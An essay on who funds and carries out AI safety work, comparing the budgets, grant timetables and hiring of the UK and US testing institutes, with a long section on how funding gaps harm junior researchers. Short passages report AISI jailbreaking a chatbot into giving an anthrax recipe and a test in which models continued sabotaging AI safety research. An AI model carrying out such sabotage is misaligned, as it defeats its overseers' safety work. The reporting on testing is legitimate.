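# Public funding for AI safety: delay, independence and the commercial incentives of large developers

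## Who pays for AI safety work, and who carries it out

Public safety funding is taxpayers' money that governments spend on making AI systems safe or on assessing whether they are. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of the same work. Who should pay for it, and whose findings should the public rely on? A common claim is that public bodies are too slow to do this work, and another is that companies have too much at stake when they assess their own products.

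The complaint that public bodies move too slowly comes from people who want them to succeed. When the British government broke up its science department in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the new arrangements would take a year to settle. "12 months is an eternity in AI," he said in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, equating it to three generations of frontier models. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the UK's testing body, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. If they are right, a grant that starts this year may pay for a study of models that few people still use when the results come out.

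Even an honest developer has a commercial incentive to judge its own model safe. If it finds the model too dangerous to release, it loses sales and may lose ground to rivals, while much of the harm from wrongly calling the model safe would fall on other people. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In the United States they largely do. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, with President Trump's blessing, under which AI companies regulate themselves and potentially each other. In the car industry, by contrast, a federal agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

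Both claims could be true. Public bodies may be slow, and companies may still be biased when they assess themselves.

### What safety work consists of

Alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how to make them do so more reliably. Researchers in the related field of control assume that some misalignment will remain, and look for ways to oversee systems despite it. Both fields do long-term research that is closer to ordinary science than to inspection.

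Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its public release. In one test for a dangerous ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and The New York Times reported that the models could do it much more quickly.

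Safeguards are measures that keep a model from using such abilities to help a malicious user, for example by refusing a request. Testers check them by trying to get round them. In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back.

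An audit is a broader check in which an outsider examines a developer's models and safety practices against some standard. It's the least settled of these activities. The draft Great American AI Act, a US proposal, would create a system of licensed private auditors called "independent verification organisations". According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but wouldn't require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

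The conflict of interest matters most for testing and auditing because they lead to a safety judgement, which is a decision or published finding about how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. A great deal of money may depend on that judgement. Alignment research often doesn't require one. A company can invent a better training method without deciding whether any particular model is fit for release, and if it publishes the method, outsiders can try it themselves.

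### Grants and government staff

Governments fund safety work either by giving grants to outsiders, usually universities and non-profit organisations, or by hiring technical staff to do it in-house.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) both funds AI safety work and carries it out. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to academic institutions and non-profits in Britain and abroad, according to its *Grants* page. Under an earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, AISI chose 20 projects on the effects of AI spreading through financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. It also runs the Alignment Project, an international grant fund for alignment research that pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists.

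The in-house side is larger. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Developers voluntarily give them access to leading models before release, which a grant alone doesn't provide.

This difference affects both of the opening claims. A grant scheme can lose months to applications and contracts, while a government team can lose them to recruitment, so "the state is slow" may mean different things in the two cases. And a professor with a grant, however independent, can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

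### The British and American institutes

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That November, Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new government divided that department's functions among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

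The American body has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the summer of 2026 AISI had more than three times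 its staff, by Transformer's count. It remains a Commerce body, although its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes.

### Where the money comes from

Money for safety work comes from governments, developers' own budgets, philanthropy, and companies' gifts to outside researchers. The reported sums are hard to compare because some are yearly budgets, some are multi-year pledges, and the largest is an estimate of what a block of shares might one day be worth.

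The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times figure of £360 million is also correct, but it is the total government backing, which would cover about five and a half years at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, which is a commitment, not a second yearly budget. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. Computing power is one of the main costs of this research, so the cash budget somewhat understates AISI's resources.

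ABC News reported that the American centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer put the centre's funding at about $15 million for this year and said AISI had almost six times as much. The figures differ because of a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to federal agencies, provided another $10 million spread over two years, or $5 million a year. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times the appropriation alone and nearly six times the appropriation plus the loan. The $15 million figure better reflects what the centre can spend this year, but it can count on only the $10 million appropriation.

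Congress may raise the centre's funding. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million for it, the most that House rules allowed the committee to include (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI's current yearly budget. Congress would still have to appropriate either sum separately.

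| Source of money | What it pays for | Latest sum | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | AISI, per year | £66 million | Yearly budget | AI Security Institute |
| UK government | AISI, multi-year total | £360 million | Commitment, partly spent | The New York Times |
| UK government | AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Commitment | HM Treasury |
| UK government | AISI's grants to outsiders | Over £15 million | Commitment | AI Security Institute |
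| US government | CAISSI, per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Yearly budget | Transformer |
| Developers' own budgets | In-house research and testing | Largely undisclosed | Spending | |
| Philanthropy | Anthropic's public benefit fund, for many causes | 5% of shares, or $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion | Pledge | VandeHei and Allen |
| Company gifts | Model credits for a British biosecurity laboratory | Up to £200 million | Commitment in kind | HM Treasury |

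The rows overlap in places, so adding them up would give a meaningless total. Only the yearly budgets come close to actual spending.

The table omits the developers' own spending, which may well be the largest item, partly because companies keep it secret and partly because it is hard to define. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. That seems reasonable, since a model that reliably does what its user wants is both safer and easier to sell. But even a company eager to publish its safety budget would therefore have to decide how much of its ordinary product development to include, and it would have good reason to include a lot of it.

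Total spending on AI is easier to find, and it is far larger than any figure in the table. Mike Dixon, another member of the House of Lords, told the chamber in July 2026 that the leading global companies would spend about £500 billion on AI this year. AISI's yearly budget is roughly £1 for every £7,600 of that. The comparison doesn't show how much of the £500 billion goes on safety, but it gives a sense of the scale of the industry AISI has to keep up with.

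### The pledges of 2026

Philanthropic funding has changed most. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value rose 50% above the baseline and the board agreed, the fund would hold 7% of the company, and its holding would be worth slightly more than double. VandeHei and Allen estimate that, with earlier pledges from founders and employees, about 20% of Anthropic's shares are now earmarked for the public good.

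At the hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, the fund's 5% would equal more than a thousand years of AISI's present budget. Safety research could receive a lot of that money or almost none, because the uses Anthropic mentions include large donations to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

Anthropic also controls the fund, which is a limited company it wholly owns. Anthropic says this structure makes it easier to switch between forms of giving, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Still, a safety researcher with a grant from the fund would be taking money from a developer, and the fund grows when that developer's share price does. A body with this backing could do excellent alignment research, but it would be in an awkward position if it had to publish a damaging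 verdict on one of Anthropic's models.

The rival pledges have even less to do with safety. Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, the parent of his AI company, which would cost about $10.5 billion at current prices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in his company through a national investment fund, which would probably need congressional approval. These plans would share the wealth from AI with the public, but they could do so without funding any safety tests.

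Older philanthropic funding is smaller in scale and supports more than research. For example, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that carried the more detailed account of the American centre's budget.

Companies sometimes support outside researchers with model credits (prepaid use of their systems) instead of cash. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits. That is up to twice the government's contribution, though honouring the credits may cost the companies much less than their face value. The offer is probably a good bargain for a laboratory that looks for pathogens, but a laboratory that relied on such credits to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would depend on the goodwill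 of the companies it was examining.

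## What bureaucratic delay consists of, and what it costs

Money that a government has committed to AI safety can take months to reach the people who will do the work. Part of that wait is bureaucratic delay, which is the time that procedures for approval, hiring, purchasing and clearance add between officials recognising a need and publicly funded work starting or reporting. Faster paperwork wouldn't help a programme that is late because the legislature hasn't funded it or because politicians disagree about whether it should exist.

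A public grant usually goes through about eight stages, and each of them protects something.

| Stage | What happens | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Budget authority | The legislature permits the spending | Elected politicians' control of public money |
| Programme approval | Officials and ministers agree to a particular scheme | Value for money against other possible uses |
| Call | The funder publishes its terms and waits for applications | Fairness to applicants the funder doesn't know |
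| Review | Experts score the applications | Quality of the research |
| Due diligence | Officials check who the winners are and whether they are solvent | Public money, against fraud, and sometimes national security |
| Contract | Both sides sign a funding agreement | Clear duties, and clear ownership of the results |
| Payment | The funder pays against reports of progress | Public money, against work that never gets done |
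| Clearance to publish | The funder checks sensitive results before release | Security and commercial secrets |

Most of these stages can't start until the one before has finished, so a month lost at any point usually delays the whole project by a month.

### Safeguards and red tape

People waiting for a grant tend to call all of this red tape. Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, pointed out in *Red Tape* (1977) that a procedure one person resents may be a protection that somebody else values. For example, a researcher with no connections may depend on an open competition, even though it is a nuisance to a professor who already knows the funder.

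In 1993 Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, proposed limiting the term "red tape" to rules that take effort to comply with but do nothing for their intended purpose. Some rules are useless from the start, while others begin as sensible safeguards and later stop serving their purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how long a rule takes to follow, so a ten-minute form that nobody reads is red tape, but a three-week check that regularly catches fraud is not. The definition is hard to apply, partly because there is no record of the fraud that a check deters.

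### Delay before there is any money

The American testing centre, then still called CAISI, ran into trouble at the first stage in June 2026. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise something closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but Transformer reported that a procedural rule stopped their amendments before anyone had formally introduced them. The rule keeps a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million, which the centre could not have raised by working faster. Presumably the rule exists to stop committees from each promising large sums to the agencies they favour without regard for the total. If so, it counts as a safeguard on Bozeman's definition, even though it held the centre to far less than its supporters wanted.

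Annual budgets are also often late, and until Congress passes a full budget, stopgap laws called continuing resolutions keep federal agencies running. *Breakdowns in the Congressional Appropriations Process* (Research!America, 2024) counts 131 of them between the 1998 and 2023 fiscal years, or about five a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest federal funder of life sciences research in the United States. Under a continuing resolution, it keeps paying for existing projects, at first at a reduced rate, but it may hold back new and renewed grants because it doesn't yet know its budget for the year (Tham, *Science, interrupted*, 2023).

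In the most recent example, the NIH had approved about 1,900 new and competitive grants by late March 2026, about halfway through the fiscal year. That was fewer than half the usual number, according to Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). The National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, had set aside about $72 million for new grants, compared with nearly $250 million by the same time in past years. A government shutdown the previous autumn was one of several causes.

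Politicians start delays like these, but administrators can make them better or worse. In the 1996 fiscal year, which had two government shutdowns, more than 40% of the National Cancer Institute's renewed projects went without funding for over 30 days. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of the NIH, Tham found that just over 10% did. The institutes run their own budgets, and the allergy institute makes a point of issuing awards from stopgap funding. This comparison covers only two institutes in one year, and other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, both went through the same shutdowns, so an agency probably has some choice about how much of a political delay it passes on to researchers.

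### Getting a programme approved

Once there is a budget, officials still need permission to spend it on a particular scheme. Westgarth, in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, describes this stage from the inside, after a year working on AI policy in the British government, mostly in the science department that then housed AISI. To spend more than about £5 million, an official will probably need approval from most of the following:

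- the official's own director, and the directors of other affected teams
- the director general
- the minister's special advisers
- the minister
- the department's most senior civil servant
- sometimes, an investment committee of lawyers, analysts and grant specialists
- other affected departments
- the Treasury
- the prime minister's office

If each of the nine takes two weeks and starts only after the one before has agreed, approval takes 18 weeks, even though none of them has held the proposal for more than two weeks.

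Westgarth's main example is OpenBind, a project to generate data on how molecules attach to proteins, for use in AI drug discovery. Only Britain's national synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, could produce the data. Even so, policy, legal and commercial teams spent months asking why the department was awarding the money directly instead of holding an open competition, and whether the project broke the law on subsidies. The question about competition is fair, since direct awards make it easy to favour friends, but it shouldn't take months to answer when only one facility can do the work. Westgarth grants that some of the scrutiny improved the project's governance, so the approval process seems to have included a useful safeguard as well as a fair amount of red tape.

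In another case, the department worried that supporting a promising British start-up would break subsidy law. Ministers can legally approve a subsidy against their lawyers' advice, and the support went ahead, with no change in the law, once a minister formally took responsibility for it. Some of what looks like slow procedure may therefore be officials waiting for someone senior enough to accept a risk.

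Westgarth wanted these projects to go ahead, and they were about using AI in science and industry, not AI safety. The essay is better evidence of how approvals are delayed than of how often this happens.

### The Alignment Project's timetable

The Alignment Project is a good case for the later stages because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its timetable in advance, in *How to apply*. Applicants first sent in an expression of interest with only a short justification of the budget. AISI planned to choose a shortlist within a week. Shortlisted applicants would then spend four weeks developing a full proposal with the help of an AISI researcher, and AISI would decide three to five weeks after that. It planned to issue funding agreements on 5 November 2025, and applicants would have a week to sign. On this timetable, the time to award, from the application deadline to a signed agreement,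 would have been about nine weeks.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* made the full set of awards public on 19 February 2026. At least one winner knew by 10 February, when the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced that the British government had granted three of its researchers two years of funding to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

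| Date | Event | Days after deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | AISI opens applications | 42 days before |
| 10 September 2025 | Application deadline | 0 |
| 17 September 2025 | Shortlist (planned) | 7 |
| 15 October 2025 | Full proposals due (planned) | 35 |
| 5 to 19 November 2025 | Funding decisions (planned) | 56 to 70 |
| 12 November 2025 | Signed agreements (planned, if issued on 5 November) | 63 |
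| 10 February 2026 | ELLIS Institute announces its grant | 153 |
| 19 February 2026 | Government announces 60 awards | 162 |

The 92-day difference between 70 and 162 days is not a reliable measure of the delay, because the government may have made its decision before the press release, which it timed for the end of an international AI summit in India. Neither announcement gives the date on which anyone signed an agreement or began work. The true time to award could be close to the planned nine weeks or more than five months.

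Some projects may also have started late because the researchers wanted time to recruit. If a university takes three months to hire a researcher, the project will start late even if the government signs quickly. One applicant complained that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, and that it would try to accommodate a start as late as March 2026.

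That said, the government's part of the timetable probably slipped somewhat. The fund received more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Screening them in the planned week would have meant handling more than 110 a day. The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million before the announcement, as new partners joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million. At £27 million, the 60 projects average £450,000 each, and at that size the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33. If AISI spent some of the extra months raising the additional money, the delay was partly useful.

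Even 162 days is fairly quick for a public research grant. Applicants to the allergy institute who succeed at the first attempt typically wait 8 to 20 months from the due date to the award. Private funders can move faster. The Astralis Foundation's autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers a final decision within eight weeks. The shortest time in AISI's plan was also eight weeks, which was ambitious for a government.

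Most of the checks in this timetable look like safeguards. AISI verified that each applicant's organisation legally existed, could stay solvent and posed no obvious risk of fraud. Commercial applicants could be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years, a limit that comes from subsidy law. The panel that judged the full proposals excluded the AISI researchers who had helped to write them. AISI also refused to negotiate its standard funding agreement. University lawyers may dislike this, but it removes a step that could take weeks.

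Pooling money from several funders made grants more complicated, because each funder could score applications by its own criteria and some could set their own contract terms. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project. Checking a paper that might teach people how to attack a model is reasonable, but researchers who sign on these terms can't be sure how quickly their results will be published.

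### Payment in arrears

The Alignment Project pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report progress against agreed milestones. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund uses the same terms. This protects taxpayers, because if a project collapses the government has paid only for work already done, but it means grantees have to cover the project's costs until they are paid.

A four-person non-profit with a five-month grant of £150,000 might spend £30,000 a month on salaries and computing. It works through the first month and sends in its report. If AISI takes another month to approve the report and pay, the team has spent £60,000, or 40% of the grant, before it receives any public money. A university can usually cover that from its reserves, but a new non-profit may have to borrow, find a donor, or decide not to apply. If the team misses a milestone because the research was harder than expected,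 the payment may be late just when the team needs the cash.

A five-month project is not unusual, since the UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. To accommodate small teams, it would consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and it let independent researchers work through a host organisation, which would receive and manage the grant. The host can cover the cash shortfall, but the researcher then needs a second organisation to agree to everything.

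Payment in arrears counts as a safeguard under Bozeman's definition because it protects public money. But it burdens a small team much more than a large university, and the fund set out to attract small independent teams, among others.

### Time spent on administration

Procedures take up researchers' time as well as making them wait. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research agencies and universities, researchers estimated that administrative requirements took up about 44% of their time for federally funded research.

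This number is striking but hard to interpret. Few researchers log their hours, so most were estimating from memory, and people who are fed up with paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The total also includes time spent writing proposals and reports, which can help researchers think. Self-reports like these can't separate red tape from useful safeguards or show how much more research people would have done with fewer forms.

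The Alignment Project's two-stage application probably saved a lot of effort. Only about 1 in 13 applicants won a grant, but AISI asked only 101 applicants for a full proposal and funded about 60% of those. The other 700 or so wrote only an expression of interest. One NIH grantee, by comparison, reported that about 10% of their grant applications get funded.

### The second round

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised that applications for a second round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, would open that summer. It later wrote on the fund's front page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

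A programme that stops creates a different problem from one that is slow. Researchers who can wait for a slow programme eventually get an answer, but if the programme stops, they have waited for nothing. Someone who turned down a job in the spring to apply in the summer would have been better off if AISI had ruled out a second round in February.

AISI gave no reason in the notice. In 2026 its parent department was broken up, researchers from its alignment team were starting a new non-profit called Resolution, and its chief scientist announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons. The first round had depended on AISI researchers working with about a hundred shortlisted teams, so a depleted staff might have struggled to repeat it. This is a guess, and nobody involved has publicly made the connection. If it's right, the fund was short of staff, and simpler procedures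 might not have saved the round.

### What gaps in funding do to researchers

The most careful evidence on the harm done by late funding comes from American medical research. The NIH's most common research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. Sometimes the NIH renews a grant but the money arrives weeks or months after the old grant has run out. This can happen because the federal budget is late or because the applicant had to revise and resubmit the application.

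*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the people in those laboratories. It covers only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, which separates the effect of waiting from the effect of rejection. Between 2005 and 2018, about 20% of the renewed grants had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or longer.

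The researchers then linked university payrolls to tax records and used a method called difference-in-differences. For each outcome, such as having a job, they measured the change from before the old grant expired to afterwards:

effect of a gap = (change in laboratories with a gap) − (change in laboratories without one)

Subtracting the second change removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as students graduating and leaving. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which nobody can prove. But the researchers found that the groups looked similar beforehand and had been following parallel trends.

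In his earlier study, which used similar data, Tham found that spending by laboratories that depended on a single R01 fell by about half over a 16-month period around the expiry date, and by 96% in the worst month. The typical laboratory had spent $17,100 a month, about $13,900 of it on wages. In the month after the grant expired, laboratories with a funding gap were paying 87% fewer people than laboratories without one.

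Many of those people found other work or came back, but some didn't. Tham and colleagues found that a funding gap made staff in single-grant laboratories 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of them had left the country, and most published less or stopped publishing. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

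The harm fell mostly on junior people. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were 6.1 percentage points more likely to end up without an American job, while the study found no effect on faculty employment. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had to look for another job while the funding was uncertain and had already moved by the time it came through.

A funding gap raises the chance of having no American job by 3 percentage points, and about 20% of the staff experienced one, so gaps account for about 0.6% of all staff having no American job (0.03 × 0.2). In total, 12.5% of staff had no American job at the end of the period, so funding gaps explain roughly 5% of those cases (0.6 ÷ 12.5).

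The NIH may be quicker to renew laboratories that it thinks are better, in which case the slow group would have done worse anyway. The results for laboratories with several R01s make this less likely. Their grants were late too, but their staff had no measurable loss of jobs or earnings, apparently because the laboratory could pay them from another grant. If funding gaps were just a sign of weak laboratories, these staff should have lost jobs or earnings as well.

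Tham found no clear effect of gaps on the number of papers that laboratories published, although he considered the estimates too imprecise to rule one out. Perhaps faculty keep publishing while junior staff leave, in which case a funder who counts papers would miss much of the damage. In the later study, gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. If that holds elsewhere, shortening a gap from four months to two may achieve very little, and funders should try to avoid gaps altogether.

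The basic mechanism should carry over to AI safety, because it requires only a small team whose salaries depend on one grant, and many safety non-profits fit that description. Gaps may matter more there because the grants are much shorter. An 88-day gap is about 5% of a five-year R01 but nearly half of a six-month project.

The labour market for AI safety researchers is very different, though. A medical researcher who loses a post may struggle to find another that uses the same skills, whereas an AI safety researcher may be able to join a frontier developer, quite possibly for more money. That person's career would be fine, and they might keep doing useful safety work, but publicly funded research would lose them. We can't tell from the NIH studies how often this would happen.

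They also concern renewals, where a laboratory already has staff to lose. A wait before a first grant probably does less harm, because the team may not have hired anyone yet. For the Alignment Project's first grantees, the greater risk comes when their money runs out. Projects lasted one year by default, so a team that began in February 2026 will finish in February 2027 and can't count on a second round to apply to.

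## Whether a government body has to be slow

Public programmes are often late, but some people make a stronger claim, which is that a government body can't keep up with AI however hard it tries. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Findings about AI safety lose most of their value within months.
2. Public bodies take longer than that to produce them.
3. The delay comes from rules that hold officials to account, and governments can't lift those rules.
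4. Therefore public bodies can't keep up.

Without the claim about accountability rules, the argument would show only that public bodies are slow now, and a determined minister might be able to fix that.

Different people hold different parts of the argument that a government body has to be slow. Tarassenko was assuming that knowledge in this field dates quickly when he called a year an eternity in AI. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, told The New York Times that governments are "losing pace every day". Vaintrob (2025) makes the fullest case that the slowness will last, in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on why the American government is slow to use AI in its own work. Vaintrob blames scarce technical staff, convoluted purchasing, old computer systems, burdensome legal requirements and incentives that make officials afraid to try anything new.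 Vaintrob thinks most of these will persist by default.

But Vaintrob also recommends faster hiring, higher pay for technical staff and wider use of special hiring powers. That advice makes sense only if governments can change the rules. Several of the obstacles, such as old computers and low pay, also have little to do with accountability. So someone can expect governments to stay slow without believing that slowness is unavoidable.

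### How quickly findings go out of date

Some findings date very quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step corporate network attack from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates computer systems that run industrial equipment.

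About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network attack in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported. A power company that took comfort from the April result would have had about 30 days before it was wrong. (AISI had warned against taking comfort from it, since the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial ones.)

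AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at hacking in general. In November 2025 it thought their abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If abilities double every *d* months, then over *t* months they grow by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/d)

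Suppose a report comes out six months after the tests. At the older rate, with capability doubling every 8 months, the newest models would by then be about 1.7 times as capable as the ones in the report. At the newer rate, doubling every 4.7 months, they would be about 2.4 times as capable. The same delay therefore makes a report more out of date as progress speeds up. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

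A good test seems to stay useful for a year or more, while a result from it may last only a month. AISI has run the corporate network attack on nine models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and it needed results from many models, most of them now outdated, to estimate the trend. Tests do eventually need replacing. Since 2023 AISI has moved from asking chatbots questions, to short hacking puzzles, to full ranges, and it now plans ranges with active defenders because the current ones are becoming too easy.

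A method can last longer still if its makers keep improving it. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared early results from a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It has since expanded the test to 297 scenarios and added a variant in which the model takes over a task after another model has begun the sabotage. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Opus 4.7, a newer one, never did. Those percentages will matter little once Anthropic retires the models, but testers can run the same scenarios on the next model.

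Trained people are probably the most durable product. The data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, recruits engineers from outside government as fellows. One early fellow, Harry Coppock, went to AISI at the start and led work on Inspect, a tool for watching what AI agents do in an isolated environment. Eoin Mulgrew, who works in the Downing Street team, says in *Rewiring the State* (2026) that fellows tend to stay in government and some set up their own teams.

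Theoretical work on alignment doesn't go out of date in the same way either, because a sound result about how to train a model safely should apply to more than one model. But it does have a deadline. If dangerous systems arrive in three years, a research programme that starts a year late has lost a third of its time, even if its results would have stayed true for decades.

The results of safety tests on individual models go out of date within months, but methods, staff expertise and theory mostly stay useful for longer. A slow public body could therefore still do useful alignment research, but it would need to be quick if its job were to tell the public whether a new model is dangerous.

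### Hiring outside open competition

AISI can't test anything quickly without people who know how. British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which makes it harder for ministers and managers to hand out posts to their friends. Such competition also takes time, and AISI was trying to hire people who had other offers.

In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces open competition. AISI's candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). That seems very fast even for technology companies, and the figure presumably came from AISI, which was asking for special treatment at the time, so the usual wait may be longer. But a researcher with several offers is unlikely to wait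 months for the one that pays least.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already allowed the commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justified it. The commission's new "class approvals" give AISI permission in advance for a class of posts, rather than for one appointment at a time. AISI can then fill those posts itself as long as it keeps to the conditions.

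Those conditions cover the type of role and how AISI recruits for it. Candidates must pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports regularly to the commission, which checks that AISI is keeping to the terms. The commission allowed a small number of posts at first, then more once AISI had improved its reporting. It also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. In the senior civil service that means directors and their superiors, so the published list probably leaves out most of AISI's engineers.

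Under Bozeman's definition, open competition is a safeguard rather than red tape, because it protects against favouritism. AISI gave up part of that protection, since people who never hear about a post can't apply for it, however rigorous the interviews are. In exchange, AISI could make offers before its candidates went elsewhere. The commission kept the checks on candidates' ability and its own power to stop the arrangement, but dropped the step that took the most time. This is fairly strong evidence that governments can lift accountability rules, since the regulator responsible for one of them lifted part of it within existing law.

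The commission's account is weaker evidence about speed, because the commission was describing its own success and gave no figures for how long AISI takes to hire. The best indirect evidence is that AISI built a technical staff of more than 100 in under three years.

### What staff give up

Faster hiring doesn't solve the problem of pay. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Software engineers at OpenAI start above that maximum, on about $238,000, and can earn more than five times their starting pay, according to figures from a salary-tracking site cited in Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

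Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, gave up more than most by joining. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

People join anyway, partly for the work itself. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist, listed access to senior decision-makers among the attractions. In his first few days he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. Mulgrew has found that many engineers will take a pay cut to work in government if the salary is enough to live on and the problems are interesting.

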